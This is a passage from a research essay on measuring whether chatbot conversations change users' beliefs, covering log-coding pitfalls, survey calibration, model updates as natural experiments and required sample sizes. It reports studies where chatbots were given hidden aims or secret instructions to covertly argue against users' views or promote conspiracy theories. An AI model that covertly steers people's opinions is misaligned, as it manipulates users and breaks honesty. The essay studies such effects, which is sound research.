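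| Between sessions | −1 to 0 | −1 |
| June session | 0 to −1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 to −1 | +2 |

Half of the March change had worn off by June, but the total is the same as if all of it had lasted. The change between sessions might be due to forgetting, a talk with a neighbour or a coding error. Researchers also shouldn't average readings taken ten minutes apart with those taken three months apart. If an updated version of the chatbot supports the cap in June, the total has no single direction, and researchers need to score each session separately.

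A larger problem is that people choose when to mention a subject again. Someone whom the chatbot has talked out of supporting a rent cap may have no reason to bring it up, while someone who still wants one may come back for another letter. Suppose 100 users support a cap in March and 20 of them change their minds. If 10 percent of those 20 mention the subject again, compared with 40 percent of the other 80, the later logs will contain two people who changed their minds and 32 who didn't. The apparent rate of change will be about 6 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. If the two percentages are reversed, so that people who changed their minds are more likely to mention the subject again, the logs will contain eight people from each group and the apparent rate will be 50 percent.

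Filling in the missing readings with each person's last known stance would count every silent user as unchanged. Calculating the range of possible rates is safer. In the first case, 66 of the 100 users never mention rent caps again, and anywhere from none to all of them may have changed their minds, so the logs alone show only that the true rate is between 2 and 68 percent.

*BeliefShift* (2026) notes that no collection of linked histories yet follows users' stances across sessions at the scale or level of detail that rigorous testing needs. Larger collections would reduce noise, but they wouldn't narrow the range, because the silent users would still be missing. Asking a random sample of those users what they now think about rent caps would narrow it.

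## Whether changed words mean changed beliefs

Suppose the coding is right, the drift score is positive, and regression to the mean can't explain it. The tenant's words then did move toward the chatbot's position, but the tenant's view of rent caps may not have changed. The tenant may have typed the new position out of politeness or to see the opposing letter, which would be agreement without belief. Logs can also miss silent change, in which a user adopts a new position but never types it.

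Psychologists have long distinguished two reasons people go along with others, either of which can lead someone to say "fair point". *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) traces this distinction to Deutsch and Gerard. The first, normative influence, comes from wanting acceptance and grows when others are watching or the relationship will continue. The second, informational influence, comes from wanting to be right and may change what a person privately believes.

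According to the research reviewed in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people generally feel less social pressure to agree with robots and virtual characters than with other people, but the pressure can increase when the machine looks or behaves more like a person. Chatbots write much like people, so some of the agreement in chat logs is probably politeness rather than a change in belief.

### Measuring words and belief in the same people

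In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both what 1,272 Americans believed and what they wrote. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and wrote a social media post about it. They then talked to one of four chatbots instructed to argue for or against the theory. Afterwards they rated their belief and wrote a post again. They also said how likely they would be to share each post, and five models jointly scored each post's stance.

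When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theory, average belief rose by 16 to 23 points. But the proportion of participants who would share a post supporting it rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. (The fourth chatbot, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions.) When the chatbots argued against the theory, belief fell by about as much. The proportion who would share a supportive post also fell, by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a critical one rose by 22.

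Someone reading only the posts would have missed most of the shift toward belief in conspiracy theories. They would also have seen some shifts that didn't reflect a change in belief, because arguments against a theory made participants less willing to promote it even when their belief in it hadn't fallen. Across participants, changes in belief and changes in posting correlated at only 0.41 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it.

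The gap between what people write and what they believe is probably smaller in a private chat, because people who worry about looking gullible to their friends have less reason to worry with a chatbot. The posting measure also combined what participants wrote with whether they would share it.

### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how much a transcript reveals about belief change in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their 1,035 participants, from the US and Britain, each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In four of the six versions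 of the experiment, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as selling something, or benign.

The team had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion, then compared the scores with how far each person's rating had moved in either direction. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to be useful. The ninth, a 1-to-5 rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people.

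The result suggests that counting manipulative replies is not a substitute for coding the user's stance. It doesn't show that stance coding would fail, because these frameworks are mostly designed to identify tactics in the chatbot's messages, not positions in the user's.

Shen and colleagues also had four models predict each person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for the frameworks. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the conversation itself carries information about belief change. It probably does, but a model could predict some of the changes from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise.

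The predictions also weren't very accurate. Ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been off by that much. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, and the other three models' by 15.6 to 16.6. All four models are fairly old, and current ones may do better.

If users read an argument and never respond to it, a researcher might try to estimate from the argument's strength whether it changed their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested a similar approach on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, then asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view.

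Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Since half the replies had succeeded, the models were right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. GLM-4.7 underestimated how many replies would work, predicting about 33 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overestimated, predicting about 80 percent. An estimate of silent change made this way would depend mostly on which model the researcher picked.

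A delta is a public statement, so it shares some weaknesses with "fair point" in a chat log. Posters may award one out of courtesy, or change their minds without awarding one. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) avoided this problem by surveying people before and after they read messages from the same forum. It too found that models had trouble reproducing how people's views changed.

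Even clear concessions are hard to convert into a position on a scale. *To Manipulate or Not* kept a running score for each debating model, which moved one point whenever the model accepted or rejected an argument. When the model was asked directly for its rating, the answer matched the score in only about a third of turns. The debaters were language models, not people, and the fixed one-point step must account for some of the mismatch. But a coder who counts every "fair point" as one step toward the chatbot uses much the same rule.

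### Words and later behaviour

Researchers can also compare what people type with what they do next. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to contact users who had recently posted toxic comments. Of these users, 893 agreed to take part. A randomly chosen control group received no further messages, while the others received messages from a chatbot that encouraged them to think about how they behaved online.

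In the first round of the experiment, users reflected on their own behaviour in 12 percent of conversations. In the second round, which used a less confrontational approach, they did so in 34 percent. One user promised to "spread less toxicity online".

Over the following four weeks, people assigned to a chatbot didn't differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were or in how often they had a comment removed. People who had sounded reflective didn't improve more than people who hadn't. An LLM judge would probably have counted many of the conversations as successful persuasion.

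The experiment didn't measure belief, so it doesn't show whether users meant what they wrote. Foote and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to look good, while others may have been sincere but failed to follow through. Many already knew that their comments were out of line, so they didn't need to change their beliefs. The most toxic users also tended to have hostile conversations, which suggests that many of the reflective users had little bad behaviour to reduce.

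Praise for a chatbot's advice can be misleading too. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as much more convincing than human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations, and the chatbot as more trustworthy.

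Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person, and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. The chatbot may have had little to convince participants of, because it affirmed what they were inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. When advisors suggested an amount, the averages for chatbots and people were within a pound of each other. So users who call an argument convincing may mean that it suited them, not that it changed anything. However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect, and its results are compatible with the chatbot having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

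A chatbot's effect on people's behaviour can also differ from its effect on the attitudes they report. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

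Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while petition signing rose mostly among people who already did. A chatbot could persuade a firm supporter of rent caps to sign a petition without changing that person's stance. Checking the log only for stance drift would then miss the chatbot's effect on what the person did.

### Evidence that conversations reflect what people think

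Casual conversation contains information about people's views, even when nobody asks for them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a chatbot for about a month about whatever they liked. A model then read each person's messages and predicted their answers to an established 57-question survey of personal values. Scores from the predicted answers correlated at about 0.58 with scores from people's own answers.

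On the survey's six-point scale, the model matched people's answers exactly 30 percent of the time and came within one point 64 percent of the time. Random answers would do so 17 percent and 44 percent of the time. The model had therefore learned something from the conversations, but it came within one point only 20 percentage points more often than chance.

The model typically made the mistake of treating silence as indifference. For example, it rated the importance of national security at 2 for a participant who had never mentioned the topic but whose own rating was 5. A judge that coded the tenant's silence about rent caps as a loss of interest would make the same mistake.

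Drift is harder to estimate than values are. Values change little in a month, so the model could combine an average of 159 messages into one estimate for each person. But each of the two readings in a drift score often comes from a single message.

### Changes that last beyond the session

A log that ends with the session can't show whether a change lasted or grew. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a milder judgment of acts the participant had rated above 5 and a harsher judgment of acts rated below 5. Participants also had neutral conversations about other acts. They rated everything again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two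 weeks later.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harsher judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (neutral conversation) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper concludes that the shifts both persisted and strengthened, but the evidence for persistence is much better. Neither shift grew by a statistically significant amount after the session, and ratings fell by 0.17 points over the two weeks whether the conversation had argued for a milder judgment or been neutral. If the growth was real, ratings at the end of the session would have captured about three-quarters of the eventual shift toward milder judgments and 84 percent of the shift toward harsher ones.

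Regression to the mean is also a concern because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale. The neutral conversations can't rule it out, since the acts in them started close to the middle on average, but Teng and colleagues report that a separate analysis ruled it out.

Participants' judgments changed even though they found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. In the donation experiment, by contrast, people found the chatbot convincing but their decisions barely differed. A user's remarks about how persuasive a chatbot was are therefore a poor guide to whether it persuaded them.

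### A calibration study

Surveying the people in the logs is the most direct way to find out how expressed drift relates to belief. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI linked 4,076 responses to its pop-up survey with the same users' conversations, but it surveyed them only once, so it couldn't measure change. Velez and colleagues measured opinions before and after eight weeks of chatbot use, among 3,160 people on a platform built for the purpose.

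A calibration study would combine these methods. Users who consent would first rate their agreement with perhaps 20 claims, including one about rent caps, so that no single topic stood out. They would then use the chatbot as usual. A user who discussed one of the claims would take a short survey on that claim and a few others the next day, and another survey two weeks later. A judge would code the session without seeing the survey answers.

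The follow-up surveys would have to include people who discussed a claim without changing their expressed stance, or the study would miss changes in belief that people didn't express. They should also include people who never discussed the claim, because survey answers change a little even without a discussion. Skipping the first survey for a random subset of users would show whether answering it affects what people later type.

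Suppose 1,000 users discuss a claim on which the chatbot takes a side, with these invented results:

| Expressed drift toward the model | Users | Reported belief moved toward the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| No | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

The log shows drift in 10 percent of users and the survey in 8.5 percent. These rates are close because two kinds of error largely cancel out. Of the 100 people who expressed drift, 60 reported no such change in belief, and more than half of the people whose belief did change never said so.

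Survey noise could account for most of the silent changes. If 4 percent of people who never discussed the claim moved as far in the same direction, researchers should expect about 36 of the 45 silent changes even without a discussion, which would leave nine to explain.

Researchers could then apply the two shares to logs without surveys. If f is the share of users with expressed drift,

estimated share whose reported belief moved = 0.40 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

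If f doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the estimate rises only from 8.5 to 12 percent. The formula also assumes that the two shares stay the same, but they may shift when the chatbot changes. Suppose a friendlier version attracts more polite agreement, so that only 22.5 percent of users with expressed drift report a change in belief. With that share, the estimate would still be 8.5 percent, even though expressed drift doubled. The shares probably also differ between kinds of statement, so "fair point" should have its own row in the table.

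Such a study would be large but feasible. To estimate the 40 percent figure to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 90 users with expressed drift, or 900 usable sessions if a tenth of those sessions contain drift. The rates assumed earlier for rent caps imply that a study pooling all political topics would find 270 to 1,400 usable sessions per million, so it would need roughly 600,000 to 3.3 million sessions in total. A panel of 10,000 people who each had about 20 ChatGPT conversations a month, as the InVivoGPT donors did, would produce that many in three to 17 months.

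### What surveys get wrong

Survey answers can be inaccurate in some of the same ways as chat messages. Someone who has just typed "maybe a cap isn't the way to go" may give a matching survey answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, or may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The survey would then appear to confirm a change of belief when the person was only being polite in the chat.

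Costello and colleagues cite evidence that participants' guesses about a study's purpose aren't a meaningful problem in online experiments. They add that such guesses should have affected posts as much as belief ratings, but the posts moved much less toward conspiracy theories than the ratings did. This second argument isn't conclusive, because moving a slider takes less effort and commitment than writing a post supporting a conspiracy theory.

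Waiting a while after the conversation before asking people their views should help show whether their beliefs changed, since they may forget what they typed or feel less bound by it. Shen and colleagues, who asked straight after the conversation, acknowledge that they can't distinguish a lasting change from "transient compliance". But the longer researchers wait, the more likely it is that something other than the chatbot has changed the person's view.

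People also make mistakes on surveys. When she saw the model's answers, one participant in the values study realised that she had misread some questions. Another blamed her habit of choosing answers in the middle, which she considered common among Koreans. Yun and colleagues also showed participants two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Five of the 20 thought the model's chart represented them better.

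When the log and the survey disagree, showing users the model's interpretation and asking whether it is right could change their answer. The participant who had given national security a 5 read that the model had given it a 2 because he didn't really think about the subject. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true."

Surveys also record an answer whether or not the person has a view. If the tenant had never thought about rent caps before writing to the council, a survey that morning would still have recorded a number. A different number that evening might mean that the tenant had formed a first opinion rather than changed an old one, and a reader could not tell which from the surveys or the log.

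## Whether the chatbot caused the change

Suppose surveys confirm that the tenant stopped supporting rent caps between March and June. The chatbot argued against caps during that time, but a newspaper columnist and the tenant's brother-in-law may have too. The chatbot caused the change only if the tenant would still support caps without it, and no log can show whether that is true. Researchers have to estimate it from other people, who may differ from the tenant in ways that affect the estimate.

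### Rival causes of a real change

News can prompt both the conversation and the change in stance. If a city with a rent cap reports a collapse in new building, people who read the story will ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot will probably repeat the bad news. Users who drop their support for rent caps during these conversations might have dropped it anyway. Friends, colleagues and landlords also change people's minds, and their arguments don't appear in the log unless the user mentions them.

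A user may also have begun to change their mind before the session started. People with growing doubts about a cap have more reason than its firm supporters to ask what is wrong with it, and the chatbot answers with a list of objections. This explanation is hard to rule out even for drift within a single session.

Selective continuation, in which users who disagree with the chatbot leave, can make a chatbot look persuasive when it has persuaded nobody. For example, 10 of every 100 supporters of a cap might drop it because of a news story, whatever the chatbot writes. If the chatbot is neutral and annoys no one, all 100 state their position again, and the log shows a change in 10 percent. If the chatbot argues against the cap, it might annoy 60 of the 90 who still support it, and they leave. Of the 40 who remain, 10 have changed their minds, or 25 percent. The second chatbot seems to have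 persuaded 15 percentage points more of its users than the first.

Experiments have a milder version of this problem. In the four studies reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), between 3.5 and 5 percent of participants left without giving a final answer. In two of the studies, the rate depended on their assigned conversation partner. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds by removing the highest or lowest answers from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same share. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans under the less favourable bound.

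This method works well when few people leave. But in the rent cap example, it would put the chatbot's effect anywhere from zero to 25 percentage points. It would also require knowing who left, and a log doesn't show whether a user left in irritation or had finished the letter.

### Why adjusting for the conversation isn't enough

A researcher might try to rule out these rival causes by comparing similar conversations. For example, they could compare users who heard many arguments against rent caps with users who heard few, adjusting for the conversation's topic, length and tone. But users help to shape all of these features. Someone with private doubts asks more questions, hears more objections and has a longer conversation, and those doubts also make a change of mind more likely.

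*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when researchers assign chatbots at random. In its example, a therapist and an internet troll both get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Random assignment can show the effect of getting the rude chatbot, but not the effect of having a rude conversation, because the people who had one differ from the people who didn't.

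Adjusting for conversation length can increase bias. If people who disagree tend to leave early, comparing only long conversations leaves many of them out.

Advertising researchers have been able to test how well adjustment works because Facebook has both detailed logs and randomised experiments. *Close Enough?* (2022) used 663 of those experiments to check two methods of estimating an advertisement's effect from logged data. Neither performed well, and their estimates differed by a factor of two to three. For one type of outcome, the median estimated increase was 83 percent by one method and 173 percent by the other.

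*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from a study of how information and media spread between people on Facebook. Without adjustment, estimates from the logs overstated people's influence on each other by 320 percent. Adjusting for demographics barely helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 percent of the bias, which would leave an overstatement of about 29 percent. Adding more than 3,700 other past behaviours raised the share of bias removed to over 97 percent.

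The equivalent for rent caps would be a record of what each user had previously written about them. Few users have such a record, and it could miss the most important difference, because a supporter who began to have doubts last week has the same record as one with no doubts.

Hidden doubts matter less when researchers compare users who typed exactly the same words but received different replies. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so it might mention housing supply to only one of them. The model has only the text it receives, so the difference between the replies can't depend on doubts that neither user expressed. Fresh and Shin treat the effect of changing one message while holding the earlier conversation fixed as a separate quantity. Two long conversations are almost never identical, so researchers have to match similar ones, and users' doubts can again affect the result through any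 details that the matching ignores. Users can also still leave after reading the reply.

### Model updates as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes what happens to people for reasons unrelated to them. A model update can serve as one because the company chooses the date. If a chatbot opposes rent caps until 31 May and supports them from 1 June, its users in the week before the change should be much like its users in the week after. About as many in each week will have read the news or be having doubts, and regression to the mean should affect both weeks equally. If users' average stance falls by 0.3 points during sessions in the first week and rises by 0.1 in the second, the difference of 0.4 points probably comes from the update.

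The researcher needs to know when the chatbot's position changed, and version names are an unreliable guide. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API, from August and October 2025. In August, the model displayed about ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy, as protective ones, such as pushback. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, but an older model, GPT-4o, scored about the same both times, so different methods are unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

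Updates also tend to change several things at once. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned Mistral's chatbot every day for a month. On 27 September 2026, the company moved the researchers' account to a new interface, where the most visible change was a renamed option. The chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became about three times as long. If users' opinions had shifted that week, nobody could have told whether the new judgments, the more cautious tone or the extra detail was responsible.

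Mistral moved its users in phases from 14 September. A gradual rollout can be better for research than a single switch, because on each day of the rollout some users have the new version and others have the old one, and a news story would affect both groups. The comparison works only if the company doesn't choose who goes first by something related to their opinions, such as how heavily they use the product.

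A switch between models isn't a natural experiment if users choose when to make it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available to them. People who try a new model early may be more curious than others, or may have started a new kind of task, and either could change what they write.

### GPT updates and the range of ideas in WildChat

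*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to use updates this way. It hypothesizes that chatbots learn opinions from users and repeat them back with added authority, so users mistake an echo of their own views for independent evidence. Each newly trained model would then narrow the range of ideas people express.

They tested this on a year of WildChat data, which had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They first removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, 5.4 million in all, and an algorithm arranged them in a tree, with broad groups near the root and specific concepts at the ends of the branches. The main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

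Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. Let T be the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B the number in the smallest branch that contains both chosen concepts. Then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log(T)

If the concepts in every pair are so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, T / B is 1 and diversity is 1. If every concept is the same, B is 1 and diversity is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000.

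Qiu and colleagues then looked for a bend in the trend on the three dates when WildChat switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This method, called a regression kink design, fits one curve to the data before the date and another to the data after it, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly. The reasoning is that most other possible causes change gradually, so they wouldn't bend the trend on that day.

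On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three updates. But for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, several other diversity measures showed no clear change and one pointed upward. The year-long trends also conflicted, with the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts falling among messages to GPT-4 but rising among messages to GPT-3.5.

An analysis of the heaviest users, which followed the same people over time, found lower diversity after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure was just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

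Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. An update might have made GPT better at programming or homework and so changed what people used it for. Even if the updates did cause the drops, the test can't show that training on users' opinions was the reason, because new versions also differ in style and ability.

Lineage diversity also has little to do with stance. A user arguing for a rent cap and a user arguing against it mention many of the same concepts, so the measure might not change even if every supporter in WildChat became an opponent.

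### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used the release of ChatGPT itself as a natural experiment. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. To allow for seasonal patterns, they compared the change around 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with the change around the same date a year earlier:

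effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used its phrases. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 points further left, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 points further right. Each shift is about 0.15 percent of the scale's width. They call the shift substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side, which can be true only if most scores are very close together.

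The obvious alternative cause is the midterm elections of November 2022, which had no equivalent in the comparison year. Rerunning the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out three weeks earlier, around election day, showed no similar shift. This test can't rule out events after the release, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December, but the shift began before then.

Even if ChatGPT caused the shift, we can't tell from the data whether it changed anyone's mind. The shift was concentrated among people who had seldom commented before. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to write. A conservative who pastes in a polished conservative comment may hold the same views as before. Wang and colleagues likewise describe their results as changes in what people posted, not in what they believed.

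It is also unclear which comments ChatGPT helped to write. The researchers classified a comment as assisted by a language model if a detector rated it among the 30 percent least likely to be human-written. Three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT existed, yet the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent probability of being human-written, so it evidently misclassified a lot of human writing as machine writing.

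### The eight-week field experiment

Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because news stories and private doubts should be equally common in every group. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. The participants used the platform for about four weeks, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

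In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was told to do this only when the topic came up naturally, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

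| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

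The covert effect was barely statistically significant, on a test that counted only movement in the expected direction. The one-point change in support for monthly payments could easily be due to chance. None of the weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect either.

One reason is that participants rarely encountered the arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and the topic came up at least once for 60 percent of the group. After five weeks it had come up for only a third of them, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page.

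Low exposure only partly explains why the covert effect was smaller than the overt one. Among people who took the final survey, the instructions raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who heard it, a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one.

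Some of the effect may also have faded before the survey. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised it moved attitudes by 0.17 SD at the time, 0.10 SD three weeks after the first measurement, and a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD by the end of the main experiment.

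Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Without that payment, more of them might have left, and a log analyst would have had to account for differences between those who stayed and those who left.

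The experiment suggests that a chatbot's average effect on all its users could be tiny even when it is trying to persuade them. Analysts of ordinary logs should therefore measure exposure separately from effect. Exposure is easier to measure because the log contains every argument the chatbot makes. Estimating the effect only from conversations where the topic came up would be risky, since people who talk about jobs and money differ from people who talk about recipes. In the experiment, the effect was 0.099 SD among participants whose conversations in the day before the final survey gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic, almost three times the overall effect. That may be because the arguments were recent or because these participants differed from the rest, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating the figure as causal.

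The researchers tested only one issue, which they chose because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive questions. The payments and added features probably also produced more exposure than ordinary use would. But the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. Participants had also used the chatbot for only four weeks and had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion, so they may have been more guarded than people are with a chatbot they have used for years.

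### How many people a study needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups to detect a difference of d standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, using the usual 5 percent significance level,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting the covert effect, where d is 0.034, requires about 13,600 people. Measurement error raises that number, and a text-based measure with a reliability of 0.5 doubles it.

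| Effect | People per group, perfect measure | People per group, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one overt conversation) | 120 | 240 |
| 0.068 SD (covert, among those who heard the arguments) | 3,400 | 6,800 |
| 0.034 SD (covert, everyone assigned) | 13,600 | 27,200 |

Velez and colleagues managed with only 2,566 people in their main comparison because they had asked participants about basic income several times before the experiment began. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* explains, earlier measures of an outcome often predict it well, and adjusting for them makes an experiment more precise. Here, the adjustment cut the margin of error roughly in half, which would otherwise have required a sample four times as large. Even so, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about half the time, or 60 percent of the time with a one-sided test.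 The true effect could therefore be quite different from the estimate.

Most log studies have no earlier measures, so they would need the full 54,400 sessions, in two groups of 27,200. Under the assumptions above about how often people discuss a single policy such as rent caps, ChatGPT's users would produce that many usable sessions in two days to seven weeks. The samples in the Anthropic pilot would be far too small.

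### Why a large log can mislead

A company with billions of conversations can detect very small differences, including those that have nothing to do with persuasion. If a chatbot has no effect on opinions, selective continuation could still create a false difference of 0.02 SD between its users and another chatbot's. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate would be 0.02 plus or minus 0.09, which is too imprecise to support a conclusion. With a million in each group, it would be 0.02 plus or minus 0.003. That interval would exclude the correct answer, zero, by a wide margin, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

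This has happened with surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two very large surveys from the pandemic, one run through Facebook and one by the US Census Bureau. In March 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults who had been vaccinated by 16 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 9, though their sample sizes implied very small margins of error. The paper calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

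A very small bias can mislead a study of drift. The covert effect, a difference of 0.034 SD between two groups of equal size, accounts for about 0.03 percent of the variation in people's answers. Any unmeasured difference between the groups that accounts for as much could hide the effect or create a false one of the same size. A researcher would have to be confident of having adjusted for almost every such difference, and the Facebook advertising results give little reason for that confidence.

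*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the designers of the Facebook survey, disputes some of the criticism, arguing that no single number can determine whether a survey is suitable for every purpose, including tracking trends. A survey that is always 10 points too high can still show accurately whether vaccination is rising. Similarly, comparing users before and after a model update cancels any bias that stays constant. But the bias in the vaccine surveys grew over time among people under 65, and an update can change the bias in a log too. If the new version argues more forcefully, more of the users who disagree may leave, and the log will show greater drift toward the model even if the update persuaded nobody.

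## Telling persuasion from learning

Even if an experiment shows that the chatbot changed the tenant's mind about rent caps, the chatbot may have done so by teaching the tenant something about housing. Persuasion and learning look much the same in a transcript, because chatbots persuade largely by supplying information.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, using one of eight strategies. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Models told to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values moved opinions less than those told only to be persuasive. Across all the versions tested, the number of checkable claims in a conversation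 accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes an experiment that limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over champion debaters disappeared.

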